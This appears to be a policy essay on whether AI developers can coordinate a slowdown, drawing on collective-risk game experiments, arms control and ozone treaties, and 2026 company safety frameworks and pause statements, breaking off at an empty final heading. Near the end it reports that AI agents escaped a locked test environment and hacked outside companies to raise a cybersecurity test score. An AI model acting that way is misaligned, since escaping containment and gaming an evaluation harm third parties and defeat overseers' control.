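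Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) found a clearer effect in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*. They recruited 351 students in Kunming, China, to play a similar game in groups of three, seven and eleven, with a 50 percent risk of loss. Some groups played in silence. In the others, players could answer up to five yes-or-no questions between rounds, for example to tell each other whether they expected to reach the target.

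| Group size | Groups that succeeded in silence | Groups that succeeded with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | just over 50% | over 90% |
| 7 | over 30% | about 60% |
| 11 | about 10% | about 20% |

Each percentage comes from only eight to eleven groups, but Wang and colleagues got nearly the same success rates when they repeated the experiment in northern China and with volunteers from 33 countries. Letting group members exchange messages nearly doubled the success rate at every group size, but groups of eleven that could communicate still succeeded less often than groups of three that couldn't.

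Members of large groups did not clearly contribute less than members of small groups. Adding players may instead make failure more likely for a statistical reason. If people typically give slightly too little, a group of three can still succeed if one member happens to be generous. In a group of eleven, generous and stingy members tend to cancel out, so the group falls short more often.

Generous players can rescue a group in these games because contributions add up. In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, players who gave at least their fair share fully made up for those who gave less in 73 of 135 games. If one racer is enough to cause an AI disaster, the other developers can't compensate for it, so the success rates in these experiments are too optimistic a guide to AI safety.

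### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in these games know exactly how much they must pay to be safe, but AI developers don't have an equivalent figure, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before people lose control of it.

Suppose ten players will each lose 50 in a catastrophe unless they contribute at least 100 between them. Restraint can then sustain itself, because if nine players give 10 each, the tenth does best to give 10 and save 50. If the amount needed is instead equally likely to be anything from 50 to 150, each unit contributed lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point. A player who gives up 1 unit therefore gains at most 0.5 in expectation. The ten players together gain up to 5 from that unit, but each does best to give nothing, so the uncertainty turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma.

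The effect of this uncertainty also depends on the number of players. With two players, the target is 20, again uncertain by half in either direction, so it could be anywhere from 10 to 30. One unit now removes five percentage points of risk and is worth 2.5 to the player who contributes it, so both keep contributing until they are safe. If the range grows in proportion to the group, cooperation holds with up to four players and collapses with six or more. Two rivals may therefore be able to cooperate under uncertainty that would prevent ten from doing so.

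Real players behave much as this arithmetic suggests. Wang and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which groups coordinated better when they knew the threshold, while uncertainty about it led to free riding. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be does not have the same effect, because a player who knows the threshold still has a reason to stay on the safe side of it.

A treaty can set its own threshold, as Scher and colleagues' draft does by limiting computing operations, so that everyone has a definite number to comply with. But exceeding the legal limit slightly does not in itself set off a catastrophe, so enforcement has to rely on inspectors and penalties rather than on developers' fear of the catastrophe.

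### Agreements that need everybody

In the treaty models, stable coalitions are small and outsiders free ride on them. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, tested whether people form such coalitions. Groups of four students in Amsterdam played twenty rounds together. In each round, every player received 20 points and could put them into a common pot. In one version, every player received 0.4 points for each point in the pot, so contributing a point left the giver 0.6 points worse off but the group better off.

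Before contributing, players said whether they were willing to bind themselves to give everything. Those who were willing then learned how many others had agreed, and voted on whether to go ahead. A single no vote would stop the agreement. If it went ahead, the members shared a small fee.

| Members out of four | Each member gets | Each outsider who gives nothing gets |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement, nobody gives | – | 20 |
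| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

The theory predicts an agreement among three players, since each earns 3.3 more than with no agreement and the agreement collapses if any of them leaves. In a second version, with a return of 0.65 per point, the theory predicts an agreement between two players.

In practice, agreements took effect 43 percent of the time in the first version and 61 percent in the second, and around three quarters of them included all four players. Many players refused to go ahead with a smaller group, even though it would have made them better off. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute this to a dislike of unfairness, because the outsider gains so much more than the members. They compare it to the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. When the United States withdrew in 2001, Australia's environment minister said he did not think the protocol would succeed without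 the Americans.

Players can gain over time by refusing a profitable agreement, even though refusing looks irrational in any single round. If three players won't go ahead without the fourth, the fourth can no longer free ride and has a reason to join. By the final rounds, between 70 and 100 percent of groups had an agreement.

The same attitude is much less useful in larger groups. In *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, Detemple and Kosfeld ran a similar experiment with groups of four, eight and twelve. They adjusted the payoffs so that a coalition containing a given share of the group was equally profitable at every size. Each player got 23 instead of 10 if everyone joined the agreement, and members still gained if only half the group joined. Even so, agreements almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve.

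When everyone was willing to join, the vote was as likely to succeed in a large group as in a small one, but that was rare in large groups. If each player has an independent 80 percent chance of being willing, all four members of a small group are willing 41 percent of the time, and all twelve members of a large group only 7 percent of the time. Players in the larger groups were also less willing to commit, and those who stayed out were less likely to change their minds after an agreement failed.

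The remaining agreements included nearly everyone. Most players wanted to go ahead with these, but a small minority strongly objected to letting even a few others free ride. This minority made up about the same share of players at every group size, but a larger coalition is more likely to include at least one objector. If each member has a 10 percent chance of objecting, a coalition of three out of four players approves the agreement 73 percent of the time, and a coalition of nine out of twelve does so only 39 percent of the time.

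Much of this failure comes from the unanimous vote. Under a minimum participation clause, signatories don't vote again once they know who stayed out. In *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011), players vote on such a minimum before deciding whether to join. In theory, players who care only about their own payoffs choose the number that is best for the group. Kosfeld's players cared about more than their own payoffs, so governments might also reject a sensible minimum because it lets a rival free ride.

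Such a clause doesn't remove the temptation to hold out either. If players can choose when to decide, they are more likely to rush to opt out when free riding pays well.

### Whether anyone feels responsible

All these players had money at stake when deciding whether to hold back. Psychologists have studied a different effect of group size, diffusion of responsibility, in which a person feels less obliged to act because others could act too.

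In the classic experiment, by John Darley and Bibb Latané (1968), students in New York sat in separate rooms and took turns talking over an intercom. One of the voices, which was a recording, then sounded as if the speaker was having a seizure. Of the students who thought they alone could hear it, 85 percent went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 percent of those who thought one other person was listening and 31 percent of those who thought four others were.

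The other listeners were recordings too, so the experiment measured what one person would do, not whether a victim would get help. The table shows the chance that at least one bystander would help, assuming that each decides independently.

| Bystanders | Chance that a given one acts | Chance that at least one acts | Chance that all act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% | 38% |
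| 5 | 31% | 84% | 0.3% |

A victim would be about as likely to get help with five bystanders as with one, because each person is less likely to help but there are more people who might. If each person's chance of helping fell more slowly with group size than it did in this experiment, the victim would be better off in a larger group. For example, if a lone bystander has a 60 percent chance of helping and each person in a group of ten has a 20 percent chance, the chance that at least one of the ten helps is 89 percent.

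Evidence from real streets fits this more hopeful case. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020), in *Would I Be Helped?*, examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more bystanders were present. Unlike Darley and Latané's students, people in the street could see each other and tell whether anyone had already stepped in.

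Some tasks in AI safety resemble helping a stranger, in that one volunteer is enough. If several companies could discover and publish a dangerous flaw in a common technique, adding more companies makes it more likely that one of them will. But if a single racing developer can cause a disaster, every developer must hold back to prevent it. The last column of the table applies to this case, and its values fall from 85 percent to almost nothing.

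As in the stopping games, adding developers makes it less likely that all of them hold back, even if none feels less responsible. Diffusion of responsibility would add to this effect and to the hazard externality, but bystander experiments are weak evidence that it affects AI companies. The students gave up very little by going for help, while a developer that slows down may lose its market. The heads of AI companies also have staff, lawyers and journalists to remind them of their responsibilities.

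### Students in place of states

The groups in these experiments are realistic in size, since two to twelve players covers the range from a contest between two governments to one among all the main American and Chinese developers. Because the experimenters assigned people to groups of different sizes, the results are also better evidence of how group size affects behavior than a comparison of real treaties, where the number of parties varies along with other factors.

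The small sums of money make these experiments a weak model of catastrophe. Kosfeld and colleagues' students earned an average of €23.90 for about two hours, and Milinski's players could lose at most €40. Someone may gamble €20 out of curiosity, but a government presumably wouldn't risk its population for that reason. Larger stakes wouldn't necessarily make players more cautious, though, because the prize for winning also grows. Milinski's 2008 experiment suggests that people restrain themselves more when they think disaster is more likely, but the students were told the odds, whereas governments disagree about the odds of an AI disaster.

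States and companies also have tools that the students in these experiments lacked. They can inspect each other, negotiate for years, pay a reluctant party to join and cut off supplies to one that refuses. The results are therefore a better guide to whether larger groups do better or worse than to how often real developers would succeed.

Another difference is that governments and executives act for other people. Milinski and colleagues tested the effect of this by dividing eighteen players into six "countries" of three, each with a representative who decided how much of the three players' money to contribute. In the first game, the representatives were chosen at random and differed from six people playing for themselves only in that they were spending their countrymen's money while those countrymen watched. They still contributed a smaller share, and only a third of their groups reached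 the target.

The representatives whom voters kept after the first game had contributed less than those they removed. Other representatives gradually learned to cover the shortfall, and by the third game they covered it fully in ten of the fifteen groups, compared with seven of the fifteen groups in which eighteen people each played for themselves. Having a few governments represent many people may therefore make coordination easier, but it can also reward a government that leaves the sacrifice to others.

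### An AI race between pairs

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 adults recruited online to play a game modelled directly on AI development. Each player ran a technology company competing against one other. In every round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely, advance one and a half steps and earn more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round.

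The player who had advanced furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and the bonus for the whole experiment was at most £5. A winner who had developed unsafely risked a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The risk rose with the share of unsafe rounds, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version.

In a race of average length, two players who always chose safety would expect about 59 units each. Two players who were always unsafe would expect about 61 units each when the maximum risk was 10 percent, but only 7 when it was 90 percent. Players still made unsafe choices about 56 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 90 percent. The rate was the same when the maximum risk was 60 percent, and rose only to 64 percent when it was 10 percent.

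People were not safer at 90 percent than at 60, and those with a taste for gambling were not less safe, though Fernández Domingos and Han had expected both. Age, sex and nationality did not predict who made unsafe moves either. People who began with an unsafe move were somewhat more likely to make more of them later.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player would play unsafe. For a player who was level with the rival and had just played safe, an unsafe move by the rival multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 percent chance to 65 percent.

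Falling behind had a smaller and much less certain effect. After a round in which both players had played safe, being one full step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent, which would turn a 50 percent chance into 57 percent. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when Fernández Domingos and Han did not account for each player's first move. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, being behind was estimated to lower the odds of an unsafe choice. All these patterns come from analyses the researchers had not planned in advance, so the paper's title overstates the evidence.

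The setback in this game also affected only the winner, so the experiment left out the shared danger that gives rivals a common interest in restraint. Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show what happens when more developers join. If people copy unsafe rivals, a third or fourth competitor gives them more chances to see one. But they might react less strongly to one unsafe rival among several than to a sole rival.

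## The historical record: arms control and ozone treaties with outsiders

Governments have dealt with free riders, holdouts and spoilers when far more was at stake than the few euros students risk in experiments. The history of their arms control and ozone treaties shows how these outsiders behaved and how members responded.

In the cases below, outsiders did the least harm when they were far behind the members, and when members had another way to get most of what they had given up. Only the ozone treaty eventually brought in every country, and its members could restrict trade with those that stayed out. None of these treaties faced an outsider that could cause the whole disaster by itself, but many researchers fear that a single outsider could do so with AI.

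### A two-country ban and China's missiles

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They gave up all land-based nuclear and conventional missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, but could still put similar missiles on ships and aircraft. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles. China never joined, and it deployed thousands of land-based missiles in that range, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the INF Treaty* (2020).

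The treaty ended on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice that it was leaving because Russia had cheated. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) sets out the American charge. Russia probably began secretly developing a cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s. It fired the missile well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile land-based missile with a forbidden range, and by late 2018 it had deployed several battalions of them. Russia replied that the missile's range was less than 480 kilometres. It also accused the United States of breaking the treaty, partly by putting launchers in Romania that could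 fire cruise missiles.

China's part in this is harder to judge. John Bolton, Donald Trump's national security adviser at the time of the decision, had proposed leaving the treaty to counter China in 2011, three years before Washington publicly accused Russia of violating it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump's Counterproductive Decision to "Terminate" the INF Treaty*. When Trump announced the withdrawal in October 2018, he called it unacceptable for the United States to keep to the agreement while Russia and China built missiles it banned (Reif 2018, *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty*).

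In the formal White House statement of February 2019, however, Trump blamed only Russia and offered to stay in the treaty if it destroyed the missiles. Not everyone in Washington thought China made new land-based missiles necessary, either. In 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest-ranking officer in the American armed forces, told Congress that missiles on ships and aircraft could already reach the same Chinese targets.

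Outsiders may have influenced Russia as well. In 2007 its defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, told his American counterpart that Russia wanted to leave the treaty to counter Iran, Pakistan and China. That year Russia proposed opening the treaty to every country with such missiles, and the United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. The Congressional Research Service also describes Russian complaints about NATO's missile defences and eastward expansion, so China and the other outsiders were at most part of Russia's motive.

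Russia's violation was probably the decisive reason the treaty ended. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both stayed in while China's missile force grew, and the United States left only after years of failing to bring Russia back into compliance. But China's missiles made the treaty less worth saving. As an outsider builds up its arsenal, a two-country ban becomes less valuable to its members even if both comply, and they have less reason to repair it after a breach.

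Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a land-based cruise missile with a range of more than 500 kilometres. In 2018 no ally had offered to host such missiles, but in 2024 the US Army took launchers for them to the Philippines.

China is also central to the dispute over replacing New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, which expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Vladimir Putin offered to keep observing the main limits during negotiations, but Trump declined, and his secretary of state called for a new kind of arms control that includes China. Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026) reports that China resists a three-way treaty,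 citing its smaller arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had at least 600 warheads in early 2025, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia.

In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that arms control talks with the US should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they had not opened negotiations by December. Waiting for China has so far left the US and Russia without any agreed limits. Washington may sincerely want a larger deal, or it may prefer to avoid limits while China builds up. Its conduct so far fits either explanation.

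### Three leaders who stopped while others went on

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Only those three countries had to ratify it, and it took effect that October. More than a hundred other countries eventually joined, but France and China, the two that mattered most, did not. France had tested its first bomb in 1960, and China tested its first a year after the treaty took effect. France set off more than forty explosions above its Pacific atolls between 1966 and 1974, and China set off more than twenty in the atmosphere between 1964 and 1980.

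The three original members nevertheless kept their promise. One reason is that newcomers couldn't bring back the fallout that had made testing so unpopular. The UN's scientific committee on radiation estimates that atmospheric tests released about 440 megatons of explosive power in total, with French and Chinese tests accounting for about 31, or 7 percent. The average person's annual radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and had dropped by about 95 percent by the end of the century. In the treaty models' terms, each country's restraint did some good by itself, so France and China were free riders rather than spoilers.

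The members had also given up very little. *30 years later* (2026), by the international physicians' movement against nuclear weapons, IPPNW, points out that all the nuclear powers continued to develop new weapons by testing underground. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, so France and China had no pause in which to overtake them.

This weakens the treaty as evidence for a small AI club. Three leaders restrained themselves for decades without waiting for everyone else, but they restricted only where they tested, and their arms race did not slow. An equivalent AI agreement might ban one especially dangerous way of training models while leaving companies free to reach the same capabilities by other means. Members of a club that slowed capability progress itself would give up much more.

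The members had little power over the outsiders. In July 1963 President Kennedy told his negotiator in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would help prevent China from getting the bomb, but Khrushchev showed no interest. France's atmospheric tests drew years of protests around the Pacific. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, which asked it to refrain from such tests while the case was pending. France ignored the request for two summers. It stopped atmospheric testing in 1974 and announced that it would move its tests underground. China last tested in the atmosphere in October 1980 and formally renounced such tests in 1986.

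The outsiders stopped 11 and 17 years after the treaty, without joining it. By then they too could get the data they wanted from underground tests, so their decisions don't show that the members' example persuaded them.

### A test ban that needs 44 ratifications

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which opened for signature in September 1996, also prohibits underground tests. It takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it. By September 2026, 188 countries had signed and 179 had ratified, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The most recent to ratify was Tonga (CTBTO, *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region*, 2026), which is not one of the 44, so its ratification brought the treaty no closer to taking effect.

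Nine of the 44 are missing. The *Draft Final Declaration and Measures to Promote the Entry into Force* (2025), written for a conference of the treaty's supporters, lists them as follows.

| Signed but not ratified | Not signed |
|---|---|
| China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia, United States | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Each of these countries can block the treaty alone, but their decisions are linked. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023. The Arms Control Association reports that it did so to "mirror" the United States, whose Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999. Such links can help the treaty as well as hurt it, since American ratification would remove Russia's stated reason for staying out.

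The treaty can't enter into force without the nine countries. NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* quotes its only fallback, which lets the countries that have ratified hold conferences on how to speed up the process. They can only urge the others to join.

Even so, nuclear testing has almost stopped. Before the treaty, countries had carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions. Since it opened for signature, only the three countries that refused to sign it have openly tested. India and Pakistan did so in 1998, and North Korea carried out six tests between 2006 and 2017.

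It is unclear how much of this is due to the treaty. Countries that wanted to test had a reason not to sign, so the signatories' clean record partly reflects who chose to sign. The established nuclear powers were also able to stop testing because they had data from hundreds of earlier explosions and could use computer simulations to maintain their weapons. But signing does create some legal obligation. Russia, as a signatory, must still not act against the treaty's purpose, even after withdrawing its ratification.

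The missing ratifications also weaken enforcement. The treaty's monitoring network already operates, with more than 300 certified facilities, but on-site inspections can begin only when the treaty takes effect. In 2026 the United States accused China of carrying out a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. Data from the network and from other seismic stations are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). An inspection soon after the event might have settled the matter, but neither country has ratified the treaty that would allow one.

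In October 2025 Trump said that he had ordered nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary denied any plan to resume nuclear explosions, and the United States had carried out none by September 2026. Lederer (2026) reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Russia and China deny having tested, but that the UN's disarmament chief warned that any new test could prompt others to respond in kind. One test would do little physical damage to other countries, but it could lead several of them to test as well. Even an unproven accusation of testing gives a government an excuse to test first.

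### How every country joined the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. When 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol in September 1987, it required them only to halve CFC use by the end of the century. Later amendments required a complete phase-out. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol, and the world has since eliminated nearly 99 percent of the substances it controls.

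The protocol could take effect only after at least eleven countries had ratified it, and together they had to account for two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. The consumption requirement made the largest consumers nearly indispensable. The United States used around 30 percent of the total, so without it, countries with about 95 percent of the remaining consumption would have had to join. The protocol met both requirements within 15 months and took effect in January 1989, when members already accounted for more than 80 percent of consumption.

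The United States, the largest consumer, also had good reason to act whatever others did. In a 1988 analysis, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $3.6 trillion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had made the same cuts alone, the benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion. Even if the agency overestimated the benefits tenfold, they would have exceeded the cost of acting alone, making this a case of what Olson called a "privileged group." No government has comparable figures for slowing AI, and slowing down would also give rivals an advantage.

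Members used trade restrictions to bring in the rest. Under Article 4, they had to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. Later rules also banned exports of the chemicals to non-members and imports of products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Non-members therefore had fewer and fewer places to buy CFCs or sell goods made with them, and a manufacturer gained little by moving there. Members could exempt a non-member that proved it was obeying the limits anyway, so the restrictions were aimed at countries that didn't obey them.

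A trade ban of this kind becomes more powerful as membership grows. In the earlier example with ten developers, each developer's payoff was 2.5 higher outside a working agreement than inside it. Suppose that an outsider loses 0.4 for each member it can't trade with. With six members, an outsider loses 2.4, which is slightly less than it gains by staying out. With seven members it loses 2.8, so an eighth developer joins, and the remaining two then lose even more by staying out. If the agreement took effect only once seven developers had joined, it would have enough members to draw in the rest before anyone had to start restraining itself. Barrett's models predict small stable coalitions, but he has argued in later work that trade restrictions did much to make this treaty an exception.

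China and India stayed out of the protocol at first. They used few CFCs per person but expected to make many more refrigerators, so in time they could have undone much of the protocol's benefit. They also argued, reasonably, that richer countries had caused the damage. The protocol already gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to comply. In 1990 the members also set up a fund to pay for the switch away from CFCs, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if further large countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, once they had these better terms.

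It's hard to tell which measure persuaded them, because the trade restrictions and the fund arrived at almost the same time. Substitutes for CFCs also appeared around then. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had long opposed regulation, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop producing them, and it later sold the replacements. Leading companies accept a ban much more easily when it also creates a new market for them.

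Universal membership didn't guarantee compliance. In 2018 Montzka and colleagues, who measure atmospheric gases, reported in *Nature* that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012. A year later Rigby and colleagues traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could tolerate some years of cheating because the damage depends on the total amount released.

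### Where AI resembles these cases

The table compares the four treaties on conditions that affected how much outsiders mattered.

| | Could outsiders cancel the benefit? | Were breaches visible? | Could members penalise outsiders? | Did substitutes exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Partly, in Asia | Only after years | Not under the treaty | Missiles on ships and aircraft |
| Partial Test Ban | No | Yes, from fallout | Hardly | Underground tests |
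| Comprehensive Test Ban | Not physically, but one test could prompt others | Yes, except very small tests | Not under the treaty | Computer simulation |
| Montreal Protocol | In time, yes | Yes, but sometimes slowly | Yes, through trade | Replacement chemicals |

If each reckless developer adds its own risk, AI resembles atmospheric nuclear testing. If one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe, none of these treaties is a good guide. Developers outside an AI agreement could also overtake leaders who slow down, which France and China could not do in the 1960s. The INF Treaty is the closest precedent for this problem, because American officials came to see it as limiting the United States but not a rising competitor.

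AI training is also harder to observe than a nuclear explosion. Large data centres are easy to find from their size and electricity demand, but from outside they look the same whether they are training a forbidden model or serving customers. The 9M729 missile raised a similar problem because its legality depended on its launcher. American intelligence noticed suspicious activity by 2008, the government publicly accused Russia in 2014, and NATO's foreign ministers fully endorsed the accusation only in December 2018. The rise in CFC-11 went unreported for about six years. Delays that long would undo pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's example. An AI agreement would therefore need inspectors inside data centres from the start. The INF Treaty had on-site inspections for its first 13 years, but the CTBT still has none.

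Members of an AI agreement could penalise outsiders more easily than the nuclear powers could. A few companies, mostly in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States, control the supply of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty uses this supply as leverage, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade in CFCs. But a country that has already bought chips can keep using them for years, and anyone can copy a published model without importing anything. The United States also already restricts chip sales to China, one of the two countries the agreement would most need as members. A threat to cut off chips has less force against China because it has been learning to manage without them.

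Substitutes helped all four treaties, because members could give up what was banned and keep most of its value. In AI, a company could earn a good deal by making existing models cheaper and more reliable, or by building specialised systems for medicine or engineering. These substitutes would satisfy a government that mainly wants economic growth, but not one that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage, because nothing else comes close to offering that.

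Substitutes can also defeat a rule's purpose. Underground tests kept the arms race going, and many of the chemicals that replaced CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, which members did not agree to reduce until 2016. Better algorithms could similarly defeat a limit on computing power, so Scher and colleagues' draft also restricts research on them, though a laboratory can hide a new idea far more easily than a missile.

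### Treaties that nobody signed

Any list of treaties leaves out the agreements that governments considered but never concluded, which makes the historical record look better than it should. Governments tend to sign when restraint requires them to give up little and cheating is easy to see, so signed treaties overrepresent problems of that kind. The INF Treaty and the CTBT both partly failed, but governments did sign them.

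The three powers agreed to the Partial Test Ban after failing to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. They had been negotiating the full ban since 1958 but could not settle how to check for underground tests. By 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. They settled for banning the tests they could detect from a distance. A historian who looked only at treaties in force would count 1963 as a success for restraint among leaders and overlook the failure to reach a full ban, which would have slowed the arms race.

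A good compliance record can mislead for the same reason. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. By this reasoning, decades without American or Soviet atmospheric tests are little evidence of whether the two governments would have kept a more demanding treaty. A treaty to slow frontier AI would require its leading members to limit the capability they are competing over. Only the INF Treaty did this to any great extent, and it covered a single class of missile.

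The closest precedent for such a request failed even though only two governments really had to agree and no third country prevented a deal. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear activity and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, would have had to stop trying to build one while the Americans still had theirs. It refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

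## What AI companies and governments did in 2026

In 2026, leading AI companies said they wanted AI development to slow down, but most added that they could do little unless others slowed down too.

During the year, companies set easier conditions for slowing down, but they also offered to slow down less. In January, the head of one company said he would support a full pause if every other company and country paused. By the end of November, another company was delaying a single model by six weeks, without asking anyone else to do the same.

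### A pause if everybody pauses

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every other company and country would join. He said he thought he would. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of the danger "if we're all racing" too fast for any guardrails, according to the Forum's transcript of a session with Hassabis. Amodei would also have liked more time, but he thought an enforceable agreement with rival governments would be very hard to reach. He argued that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and the two of them could work something out.

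Hassabis was agreeing to the highest possible participation threshold. Amodei wanted fewer players, so that an agreement between two would be enough.

Such statements are weak evidence of what a company would do. In the two-country stag hunt, even a country that intends to race does better if its rival shows restraint, so it too has a reason to promise restraint. The game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990 that a promise carries no information if sincere and insincere players would both make it. A promise that depends on every developer in the world commits a company to even less, because one refusal releases everybody else.

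### Escape clauses in the safety frameworks

Frontier developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed it to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped that commitment. It now plans to delay development if it believes both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. It argued that if only careful developers stopped, the least careful developers would set the pace of AI development.

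From October 2024, a footnote to the old commitment already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach the same level of danger without equivalent protection. The reasoning was that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have similar clauses. Under the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind is vaguer. In its February 2025 framework, it warns that some precautions do little good unless the whole industry takes them, and that its decision to adopt them may depend on whether other companies do.

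These clauses make sense if one reckless developer is enough to create the whole danger. If each developer adds its own risk, the clauses excuse a company from reducing a danger that it could reduce alone. They also become easier to trigger as more developers join, because each newcomer might be reckless enough to trigger them.

California's SB 53, in force since January, fines large developers that don't follow their own published safety frameworks. But it lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons.

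### From an offer to a request

On 4 June Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers "at or near the frontier" did so in a way it could verify, a narrower condition than Hassabis's. The offer appeared in an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that a market leader was publicly offering to halt work on its most profitable products.

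Anthropic would pause only if several well-funded developers, in more than one country, stopped under the same conditions and could check on each other. They would also have to agree on what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic would not go first because it thought pausing alone would only change which company was in front and might let the least cautious developers catch up.

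On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as one of a series of disclosures that moved senior researchers towards supporting a slowdown.

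The breach also tested OpenAI's pledge, in its safety framework, to pause development if a model reached the highest risk level, "critical", until the company had better controls. Several outside experts thought the agents might have reached that level, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but OpenAI had not confirmed whether they had. The pledge doesn't depend on what rivals do, but OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the critical level.

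A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 listed signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of pausing later.

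John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Such common knowledge could reduce the mutual doubt that undermines cooperation in a stag hunt. But most signatories were employees, so the signatures are better evidence of what researchers want than of what boards and investors would accept.

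In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Tens of thousands of people signed the appeal, but as Felstead points out, no company paused.

### Nine hours in September

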